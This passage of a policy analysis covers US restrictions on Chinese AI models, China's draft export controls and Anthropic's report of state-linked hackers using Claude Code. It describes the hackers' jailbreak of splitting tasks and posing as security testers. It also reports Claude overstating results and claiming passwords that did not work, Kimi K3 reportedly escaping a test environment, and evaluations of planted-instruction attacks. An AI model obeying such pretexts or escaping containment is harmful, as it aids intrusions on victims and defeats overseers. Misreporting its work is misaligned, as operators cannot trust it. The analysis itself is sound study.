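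The sale met the ownership threshold, but it is much harder to see how it ruled out every operational relationship with ByteDance. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argues that the deal made the main complaints about TikTok worse. In October 2026 Politico reported that American employees were still working with ByteDance teams on new features and content moderation, and using ByteDance's messaging software. According to menow.fr's summary of the investigation, *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), Politico offered no proof that the Chinese authorities were reading American data or steering recommendations.

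Some members of Congress have also criticised the deal for leaving open the risk of Chinese manipulation, according to Kommersant's article *The Information*. Will Farrell, the joint venture's security chief, was due to testify on 15 September, according to Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, but the company withdrew. In November The Information reported that he would instead attend a public round table of the House China committee on 15 December, though Reuters said in *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine* that it could not confirm this. Germany and Austria want European owners to take over TikTok's business in the European Union, according to Constantin (2026), in *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*. TikTok says the plan has no merit.

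The law partly succeeded. ByteDance had resisted a sale since 2020 and gave up majority ownership only after Congress threatened the companies that carried its app. But the law's effect depended on Trump, who had changed his mind. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, came out against the bill in March 2024 and later credited the app with helping him win young voters. Congress had left enforcement and the judgement of any sale to the executive branch, and nobody else could easily force the government to act. The aviation security law of 2001, by contrast, created an agency with staff at every checkpoint, so a president could not have suspended it with a letter. A security law passed quickly after an AI crisis would be easy to suspend if it relied on the attorney general alone.

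### Speed without much spillover

The TikTok law bound American companies, since Apple, Google and Oracle faced the fines, but it only required them to stop serving one foreign-owned app. It did not restrict what Facebook, YouTube or Google could collect about their own users.

Supporters of the bill knew that TikTok's data collection was not unusual. In the House speech *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, Pallone (2024), the Energy and Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, complained of "invasive surveillance practices" by large technology companies before backing the bill. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, called it a "first step", but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* makes clear that she meant a step towards further laws on apps controlled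 by adversaries. In April 2024 she and Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a general privacy law, and in June her committee cancelled its vote on it. In July the Senate passed a bill on children's safety online by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. General privacy bills had been failing for years over whether they should override state laws and let individuals sue, so the TikTok law did not cause these failures, but it did not help the bills pass either.

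The closest thing to spillover was a companion law in the same package, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–50* (2024). It bars data brokers, which trade in personal information, from passing Americans' sensitive data to a foreign adversary or a company it controls. The law places a real duty on American firms, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Brokers may still sell the same data to other buyers, so the law limits China's access to the data without otherwise restricting its sale.

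The Supreme Court's reasoning also makes it easier to restrict foreign-controlled companies without regulating American ones. TikTok objected that other apps collected just as much data, and the justices replied that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. They accepted special treatment for TikTok because a foreign adversary could control it. An American platform, or an American AI developer that claimed its model's output as speech, could not be singled out on that ground.

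The precedent fits a Chinese chatbot app better than a Chinese model that people can download. The app sends its users' conversations to a company that Beijing can compel to hand them over, so the data argument applies. But the president probably couldn't use the 2024 law against it, because users of a typical chatbot don't see one another's posts. Congress would need to pass a new law, such as one of the bills legislators have since written against Chinese AI models.

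An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives the government much less to act on. An American company can run one on its own computers without sending any data to the developer in China. A forced sale would achieve little because thousands of people would already have the model. Officials could still order American hosting sites and cloud companies to remove it, but copies would remain, and the burden would fall on American businesses that had built products on it.

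The remaining security argument is that the model might contain hidden instructions or favour Beijing's views. A court might accept a ban based on hidden instructions that sabotaged users' software, because that would be a security problem rather than a speech problem. A ban aimed at the model's opinions would look much more like the manipulation argument that the justices declined to endorse. A president who relied on IEEPA would also have to explain why published parameters were not informational material under the Berman amendments, which no court has yet decided.

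## DeepSeek, Kimi and US restrictions on Chinese AI models, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at mathematics and programming. On 27 January, investors alarmed by DeepSeek's apparently low costs sold American technology shares. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators compared this figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

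Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against California's SB 1047, called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The label spread widely, according to an article published a year later on Just Security, a website on security law and policy. As in 1957, Americans argued about why a rival had caught up.

Sacks cited R1 to defend Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and Amodei cited it to call for tighter chip controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with American export limits, so Amodei could argue that the limits had been too loose. Critics of the controls could reply that the shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban both imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. None of these proposals put new safety rules on American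 AI developers, though tighter chip controls would have reduced Nvidia's sales.

The market recovered quickly, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The restrictions on DeepSeek kept accumulating.

### What governments restricted

The first restrictions came within days. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* dates the Pentagon's first block to 28 January 2025.

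| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | The Pentagon, the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department block DeepSeek | Each agency's control of its own equipment | Agency staff |
| From January 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee restrict it on government devices | State orders and rules | State employees |
| February 2025 | Members of both parties propose a ban on all federal devices | Bill only | Nobody |
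| December 2025 | The annual defence act tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI | Act of Congress | The Pentagon and contractors doing its work |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies | Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act | Pentagon purchasing |
| July 2026, public in October | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies and their suppliers |

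The measures that took effect applied only to what governments buy or use, so private companies and individuals could still use DeepSeek. Because the measures did not limit what citizens could read or publish, officials avoided the free speech disputes that had stopped Trump's first orders against TikTok. They also had a precedent, since Congress had banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022.

Alibaba challenged its listing in court. A July memo in the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) exempted the company from one consequence of the listing until a judge ruled, but directed contracting officers to apply the rest.

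In 2025 a committee of several US departments approved, on security grounds, adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The administration had still not listed them in June 2026 because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

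Adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List might have changed little for its American users. The department added Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, in January 2025. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, notes that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have since built Zhipu's models into their products. The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company, so it does little to stop them from downloading models the company releases for free.

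### The debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that K3 topped a ranking of models' website code within hours, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

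Officials in Washington returned to proposals that colleagues worried about innovation had blocked. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarises an Axios report, officials had considered the Entity List, public warnings to businesses, draft Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models, and an executive order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability if the models were compromised.

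By July several opponents of these measures had left the government. The remaining officials still preferred purchasing rules, the threat of listing and public pressure on American users, an approach one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources said that large AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models every few months.

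Homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July, eight days after K3's release, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. He acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an inter-agency body that reviews suppliers. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies had 60 days from the signing to ask for exceptions, so the deadline passed about four weeks before the public learned of the order on 19 October.

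The order directed civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, and to remove them at once. It exempted national security systems, which fall under other authorities, and required the secretary to review the ban every year. DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer it named, even though Kimi had prompted that summer's debate.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

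DHS gave data transfer as its main reason. DeepSeek's hosted service stores users' information on servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to companies' systems. Mullin warned that prompts typed by federal staff could give Beijing useful intelligence. He also cited research that found critical security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

This evidence concerns the app and the hosted service, but the order also covered tools built on downloaded DeepSeek models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that, for those tools, DHS relied on the possibility that the models contain malicious code or other weaknesses. That possibility may be reason enough for a cautious buyer to avoid the models, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted a weakness in them.

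The best public evidence about the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

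In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines results from the two evaluations.

| Test | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common trick to get round safeguards | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 8% |
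| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 (Kimi K3) | Step 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 (Kimi K3) | 20 of 41 |

The first row shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker. The other two rows show that the best American models were much better at hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. American developers therefore had the more dangerous systems, and the difference in risk to the public depended on how well their safeguards worked. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and nobody can recall its open weights.

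Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded from the DeepSeek results that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, the office that produced the results, has since lost some of its independence, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee. CAISI's head lasted four days in April 2026, and the next director resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments and that the office's latest evaluations no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship.

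The most serious accusation is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access limits to collect its models' answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the accused companies, but the government soon repeated their claims.

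In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, a month before Trump was due in Beijing (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory gave unusual detail about which American models each company had copied and how it had hidden its requests. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation.

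The agencies were less sure about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing had ordered them. They also accepted that distillation is legitimate when a developer has permission. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, their complaint was about fraudulent accounts and evaded controls. The accusations, if true, show harm to American companies and to the American lead, but not to people who use the copied models. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers does not stop anyone from distilling American models.

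### Beijing's answer

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When the DeepSeek order became public, China's Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington "immediately correct wrong practices" and said the ban ignored understandings between Trump and Xi. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* reports that the ministry asked the United States to use the two governments' new AI dialogue instead.

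The State Department had imposed sanctions the same day on five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets. One was a company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted him in January, but a court partly overturned the conviction in August. The ministry said China's progress came from long-term investment and had nothing to do with theft.

Beijing had retaliated more directly in June. Two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies subject to procurement restrictions, China barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies and banned government purchases of products made by 46 more, mostly in defence. CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a Japanese trade-security bulletin, describes both measures. Neither government put any new duty on its own AI developers in this exchange.

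### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three days before DHS published its order, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 that concern AI, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require licences for the other 17.

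A company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code and other core technology once the model crossed any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares existing models with these thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training | None released, since the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
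| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety or another measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The first threshold, for training compute, matches the one in Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53, but Chinese developers are short of computing power and have not reached it. They often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one task, so a threshold based on the number of parameters covers their strongest models better. A company could still avoid that threshold by making its next model slightly smaller.

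Separate rules would apply to training data. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, could not leave the country. One trained on "important data" would need a licence, unless that data was already lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and met further conditions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

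The exemptions are broad. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an app or website. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and for models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers abroad. But an analyst quoted in Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, thinks the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. ChinaTalk points out that developers now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

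The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ban on exporting tools for cyberattacks fits the aim of preventing misuse. The licences for large models are poorly suited to keeping AI under human control, because the draft limits where a model's core technology may go, not what Chinese companies may build or how they must test it. A model that escapes its operators' control is just as dangerous inside China. ChinaTalk reads the controls on large models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property.

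If China's proposed export controls take effect, the US and Chinese governments will both be hindering the spread of Chinese open-weight models, the US because it fears that Americans will come to depend on them and China because it fears giving its best technology away. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. One part has already been in force since 16 October and requires Chinese companies to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, or pass into foreign ownership.

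### Whether any restriction has spilled over

The DHS order binds American companies only as suppliers to the government. A software firm that sells the government a tool built on DeepSeek must rebuild it on another model or lose the sale. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the same effect from the first public order under the 2018 law. That order barred contractors from supplying Acronis software. American firms may carry on as before once they drop the foreign party, as they may under the law that stops data brokers from selling to China.

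American developers came closest to binding limits through export controls meant to keep their models from foreign rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration prepared to restrict exports of the weights of the most advanced American models. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) reported that the draft rule covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations and aimed to limit foreign access to their weights to selected recipients. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

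On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* says the department cited national security and later lifted the restrictions. They had ended by early July. This is the clearest case of spillover, because the department used a power meant for foreign trade to limit what an American developer could do with its own product. But the restrictions lasted less than a month, and they limited who could use the models but set no safety requirements. Controls on chips and cloud computing followed in November 2026.

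Some federal purchasing rules apply to every AI developer, not only Chinese ones. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's buying, has added contract terms requiring companies to protect government data handled by large AI models. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped its own staff from using commercial AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, and directed them to an internal one, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*. These rules came from ordinary concerns about confidential data, so they are weak evidence that action against China leads to action at home.

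CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy dangers in Mullin's letter could also apply to American models. Officials could address those dangers with one standard for all models, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would set tests for hidden instructions, weak safeguards and foreign propaganda, and any model that passed would count as safe, regardless of where it was made. The institute cannot make its standards binding, but cloud companies and federal buyers could require them, as the Pentagon did with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive information. The article estimates that CAISI could run regular evaluations for $60 million a year. It also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, so the standard's supporters may see it mainly as a way to exclude China.

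Restrictions on Chinese models may also replace domestic rules. By October 2026 the federal government had spent 21 months restricting DeepSeek, while Congress had passed no law requiring American developers to test their own models. OpenAI's submission to the White House opposed state AI laws and also called DeepSeek state-controlled. Lutnick cited DeepSeek's poor safeguards as a reason to buy American, though he could also have cited them to argue for a minimum standard.

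Yet few people in Washington simply wanted to trade domestic AI regulation for restrictions on Chinese models, or the reverse. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation also blocked the proposals against Chinese open models, and Sacks opposed both. The same officials helped stop the proposal to make American hosts liable, which would have imposed duties on domestic companies.

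Khanna's letter shows how easily attention focuses on the foreign product. He wrote that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had done something similar the month before. Khanna, whose committee deals only with China, asked Lutnick how the department would stop future Chinese models from causing such incidents.

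## Anthropic's report of a Chinese AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. The distillation dispute was about Chinese firms copying American models, but these hackers had apparently used an American model to spy. Politicians could therefore blame either China or Anthropic, whose model had carried out most of the hacking. Almost everything the public knew about the campaign came from Anthropic.

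### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company said it noticed the activity in mid-September. The hackers tried to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, it closed the hackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

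The hackers worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself. They broke the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security firm test defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, mostly with tools that anyone can download. The hackers chose the targets and decided whether to attack and what to take.

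Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the share depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings, so the human share of the time would be only about 4 per cent at the midpoints. The human share of important decisions would be far higher, since people made perhaps four to six of them in each intrusion.

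Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check what it told them. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". It wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

The claim that AI did much of the work was still plausible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March hackers had been copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By June Anthropic had found hackers who let Claude carry out parts of an attack under close direction. The September campaign continued that trend. Anthropic's evidence came from its own records of what users had asked Claude to do, but it was much harder to establish who those users were.

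### How investigators identify a hacker

Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence, because a hacker can hide or fake any one of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as servers and malicious code | A link to earlier attacks by the same group | Hackers rent servers, borrow code and plant false clues |
| Habits, such as working hours, language and usual methods | Roughly where the operators live and how they work | Many people share a time zone, and one group can imitate another |
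| Motive, judged from the targets and what the hackers took | Which governments would want the results | Several governments may want the same secrets |
| Secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants | Who gave the orders | Governments rarely publish it, so outsiders must trust them |

Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left code that pointed towards North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, but many security researchers found the published evidence weak. Weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had earlier penetrated North Korean networks, which would explain why officials were so sure.

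Anthropic's online announcement expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for judgements based on good information from several sources, though such judgements can still be wrong. The full report gave no level of confidence and stated the group's identity as a fact. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, pointed out that the report named no victims and did not explain how the company had identified the hackers.

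The explanation came five weeks later, at a congressional hearing transcribed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave three grounds in his written testimony:

- technical evidence from the network that the hackers had used to disguise their location
- targets that matched those the Chinese state was known to pursue
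- operators who kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays

These grounds suggest that the operators worked in China on targets that interested the Chinese state, but they do not show that an official gave the orders. In 2024, leaked files revealed that i-Soon, a private Chinese contractor, had hacked foreign governments and sold the results to Chinese agencies, so hackers can serve a state without working directly under it. The evidence about holidays is also puzzling, because Graham said that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which places the detection in September, before China's autumn public holiday began on 1 October. Anthropic may have watched the same people over a longer period, but Graham did not say so in his testimony.

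AI changes this kind of detective work. When hackers use a commercial model, its developer can read their instructions, which the victims never see. The developer therefore has unusually good evidence, but this makes the tool's supplier the main witness. Hackers' habits become less useful as clues, because different groups using the same model and free tools will leave similar traces, and an agent that works through the night hides its operator's time zone. GTG-1002 still revealed its working hours because people had to approve each major step.

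An agent may also do something that nobody ordered. Identifying its operator would then not settle who was to blame. Investigators would also have to ask what the operator had told it to do and what its developer could have foreseen. This was not the case in the campaign Anthropic described in 2025, because people had picked the targets. The question of blame became urgent in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an attacker it could not identify.

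### The argument over proof

Many security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints. Without these, organisations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them too. Kevin Beaumont, a well-known security researcher, made the same complaint, as quoted in Digit Patrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. One consultant summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts Anthropic's report with a recent advisory from American and allied agencies on Chinese espionage, which did include detailed indicators.

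Publishing the indicators would have done more to help potential victims than to prove who was responsible. A list of server addresses does not show who rented them, although other security firms could have compared it with their own records of Chinese groups. Beaumont also thought that existing defences would probably catch the free tools the hackers had used, in which case defenders lost little by not having the indicators. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. This was a reasonable answer to the complaint about defence, but it did not let outsiders test the accusation against China.

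China denied the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the details, that the accusation had no evidence behind it and that China opposes hacking (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Beijing gave a similar response in 2023, when it called a report on Chinese-linked hackers by Mandiant, an American security firm, "far-fetched and unprofessional" (Fortune, 2023).

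The Chinese government has also made accusations without publishing its evidence. In October 2025 it accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. It said it had evidence but included none in its post, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing dismisses accusations from governments as well as from companies. Its Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' distillation accusations groundless, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A company's evidence therefore matters mainly for persuading Americans and their allies.

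Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* mentions researchers who saw the report as marketing that exaggerated what AI could do. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the news by calling for AI regulation to become an urgent national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that shape rules to suit themselves. LeCun also had a stake in the debate, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models, which strict rules might restrict.

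The incident suited Anthropic's policy aims, which already included tighter chip controls. On 2 December, less than three weeks after the report, the company's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), testified to a Senate subcommittee on *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. A company that wanted only publicity would probably not have described how a simple false story had fooled its model, though Graham's estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team did advertise Claude's abilities. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want independent confirmation, but not evidence that the accusation was false.

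Anthropic itself asked why it should keep releasing models that hackers could misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders, and that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI companies would respond to an attack by arguing that the world needed more AI for protection.

### What Congress heard

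On 26 November three Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its subcommittees asked Amodei to testify. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025), they based their account of the campaign on Anthropic's report and an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. They wrote that the hackers had succeeded "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", and credited Anthropic with a central role in stopping them. They had therefore accepted the company's account of who was responsible and of its own precautions before the hearing began.

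Anthropic sent Graham to the hearing on 17 December, where several members described the attack in stronger terms than he did. His written testimony said that the targets were foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called it the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who led the hearing, called it an "intentional attack to undermine the United States of America". Both men presented the nation as the thing under threat, which securitization theory calls the referent object. Nobody on the committee challenged the attribution.

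They agreed much less about the remedy.

| Speaker | What he wanted |
|---|---|
| Magaziner | To stop sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and a national baseline of standards for AI products |
| Shri Thanedar, Democrat | To stop the chip sales, and a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats |
| Ogles | Closer cooperation between companies and government, without slowing innovation |
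| Morgan Luttrell, Republican | To keep developing AI quickly, because "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going" |
| Graham | Wider government testing of models, faster sharing of information, AI tools for defenders and tight chip controls |

Most of these remedies predated the incident. The information-sharing law was due to expire on 30 January 2026, and Democrats had been attacking the chip sales since President Trump agreed earlier that month to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Graham tied the incident to his company's long-standing position on chips. He argued that the hackers had used an American model, and so could be caught by Anthropic, because export controls had kept China from building better ones. If China had equally good models of its own, he warned, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". This is a strong point about monitoring, but it is also a version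 of the race argument, because it implies that the United States should stay ahead. It has little bearing on how safe American models must be.

Magaziner came closest to asking for regulation of American companies. He thought a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should itself have raised an alarm, and he asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered by describing his company's voluntary security framework. Magaziner's time then ran out, and the hearing moved on without a proposal for binding standards.

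Although the incident involved an American model, discussion soon turned to a Chinese one. Michael Coates, a security investor, cited research by the security company CrowdStrike that found DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when requests mentioned topics such as Tibet. He proposed that software contracts list the AI models in a product and where they come from. This would have placed a new duty on American suppliers in order to reveal foreign models.

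The hearing created no new duties, though Ogles suggested afterwards that his subcommittee might form a working group, according to Axios. Murphy's call for regulation had led to no federal testing law by October 2026. The tougher China policy did not follow automatically either. Trump approved the H200 sales less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the same month he signed the executive order against state AI laws. Both decisions loosened controls and came from arguments that had begun before the espionage report.

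### Why the American product escaped most of the blame

The incident barely qualified as an AI crisis. A congressional committee took it up, but the public never saw a victim, and espionage leaves no blackout or wreckage to film. On September 11, by contrast, airport checkpoints failed in full public view. Claude's safeguards also failed, but an Anthropic employee explained that failure to Congress, and no victim came forward with a different account.

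The facts would have supported a case for regulation. Hackers had misused a widely sold product by giving it a false story, and Anthropic had taken up to two weeks to notice. Binding rules could have required developers to detect such misuse within a set time, report it to the government and publish enough evidence for others to check. Those duties would apply whether or not the hackers worked for Beijing, and Graham said that every developer's models were open to this kind of misuse.

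The same facts also supported acceleration. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican and one of the three chairmen, warned that even if American companies blocked such attacks, hackers would find the technology elsewhere. Abiri's case for regulation had the same problem, because spies could switch to a foreign open-weight model that nobody monitors. This is a stronger objection to limiting what American models can do than to requiring reports of misuse, which would be a small burden and would not help China.

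Attributing the attack to China strengthened the case for acceleration because members of both parties already saw China as an enemy. If the hackers had been an unknown criminal gang, Ogles could not have described the attack as an attempt to undermine the United States, and Magaziner's question about safeguards might have received more time. Evidence from one hearing cannot prove this, but survey experiments, discussed later, can test how naming a culprit changes what people want.

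Anthropic briefed House members again in 2026, this time in private, on subjects including Mythos, its most capable model at hacking. A person who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving America's advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power".

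## Emergency powers a US president could use, and their use on AI so far

The House hearing on the Claude espionage campaign ended without new rules. After a worse incident, a president could act without waiting for Congress, because existing laws let him block transactions, close communication links or direct companies' production. Congress wrote most of these laws to deal with foreign enemies, wars and shortages, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to AI. The table sorts the main ones by whether they are better suited to stopping an AI system or speeding up its development.

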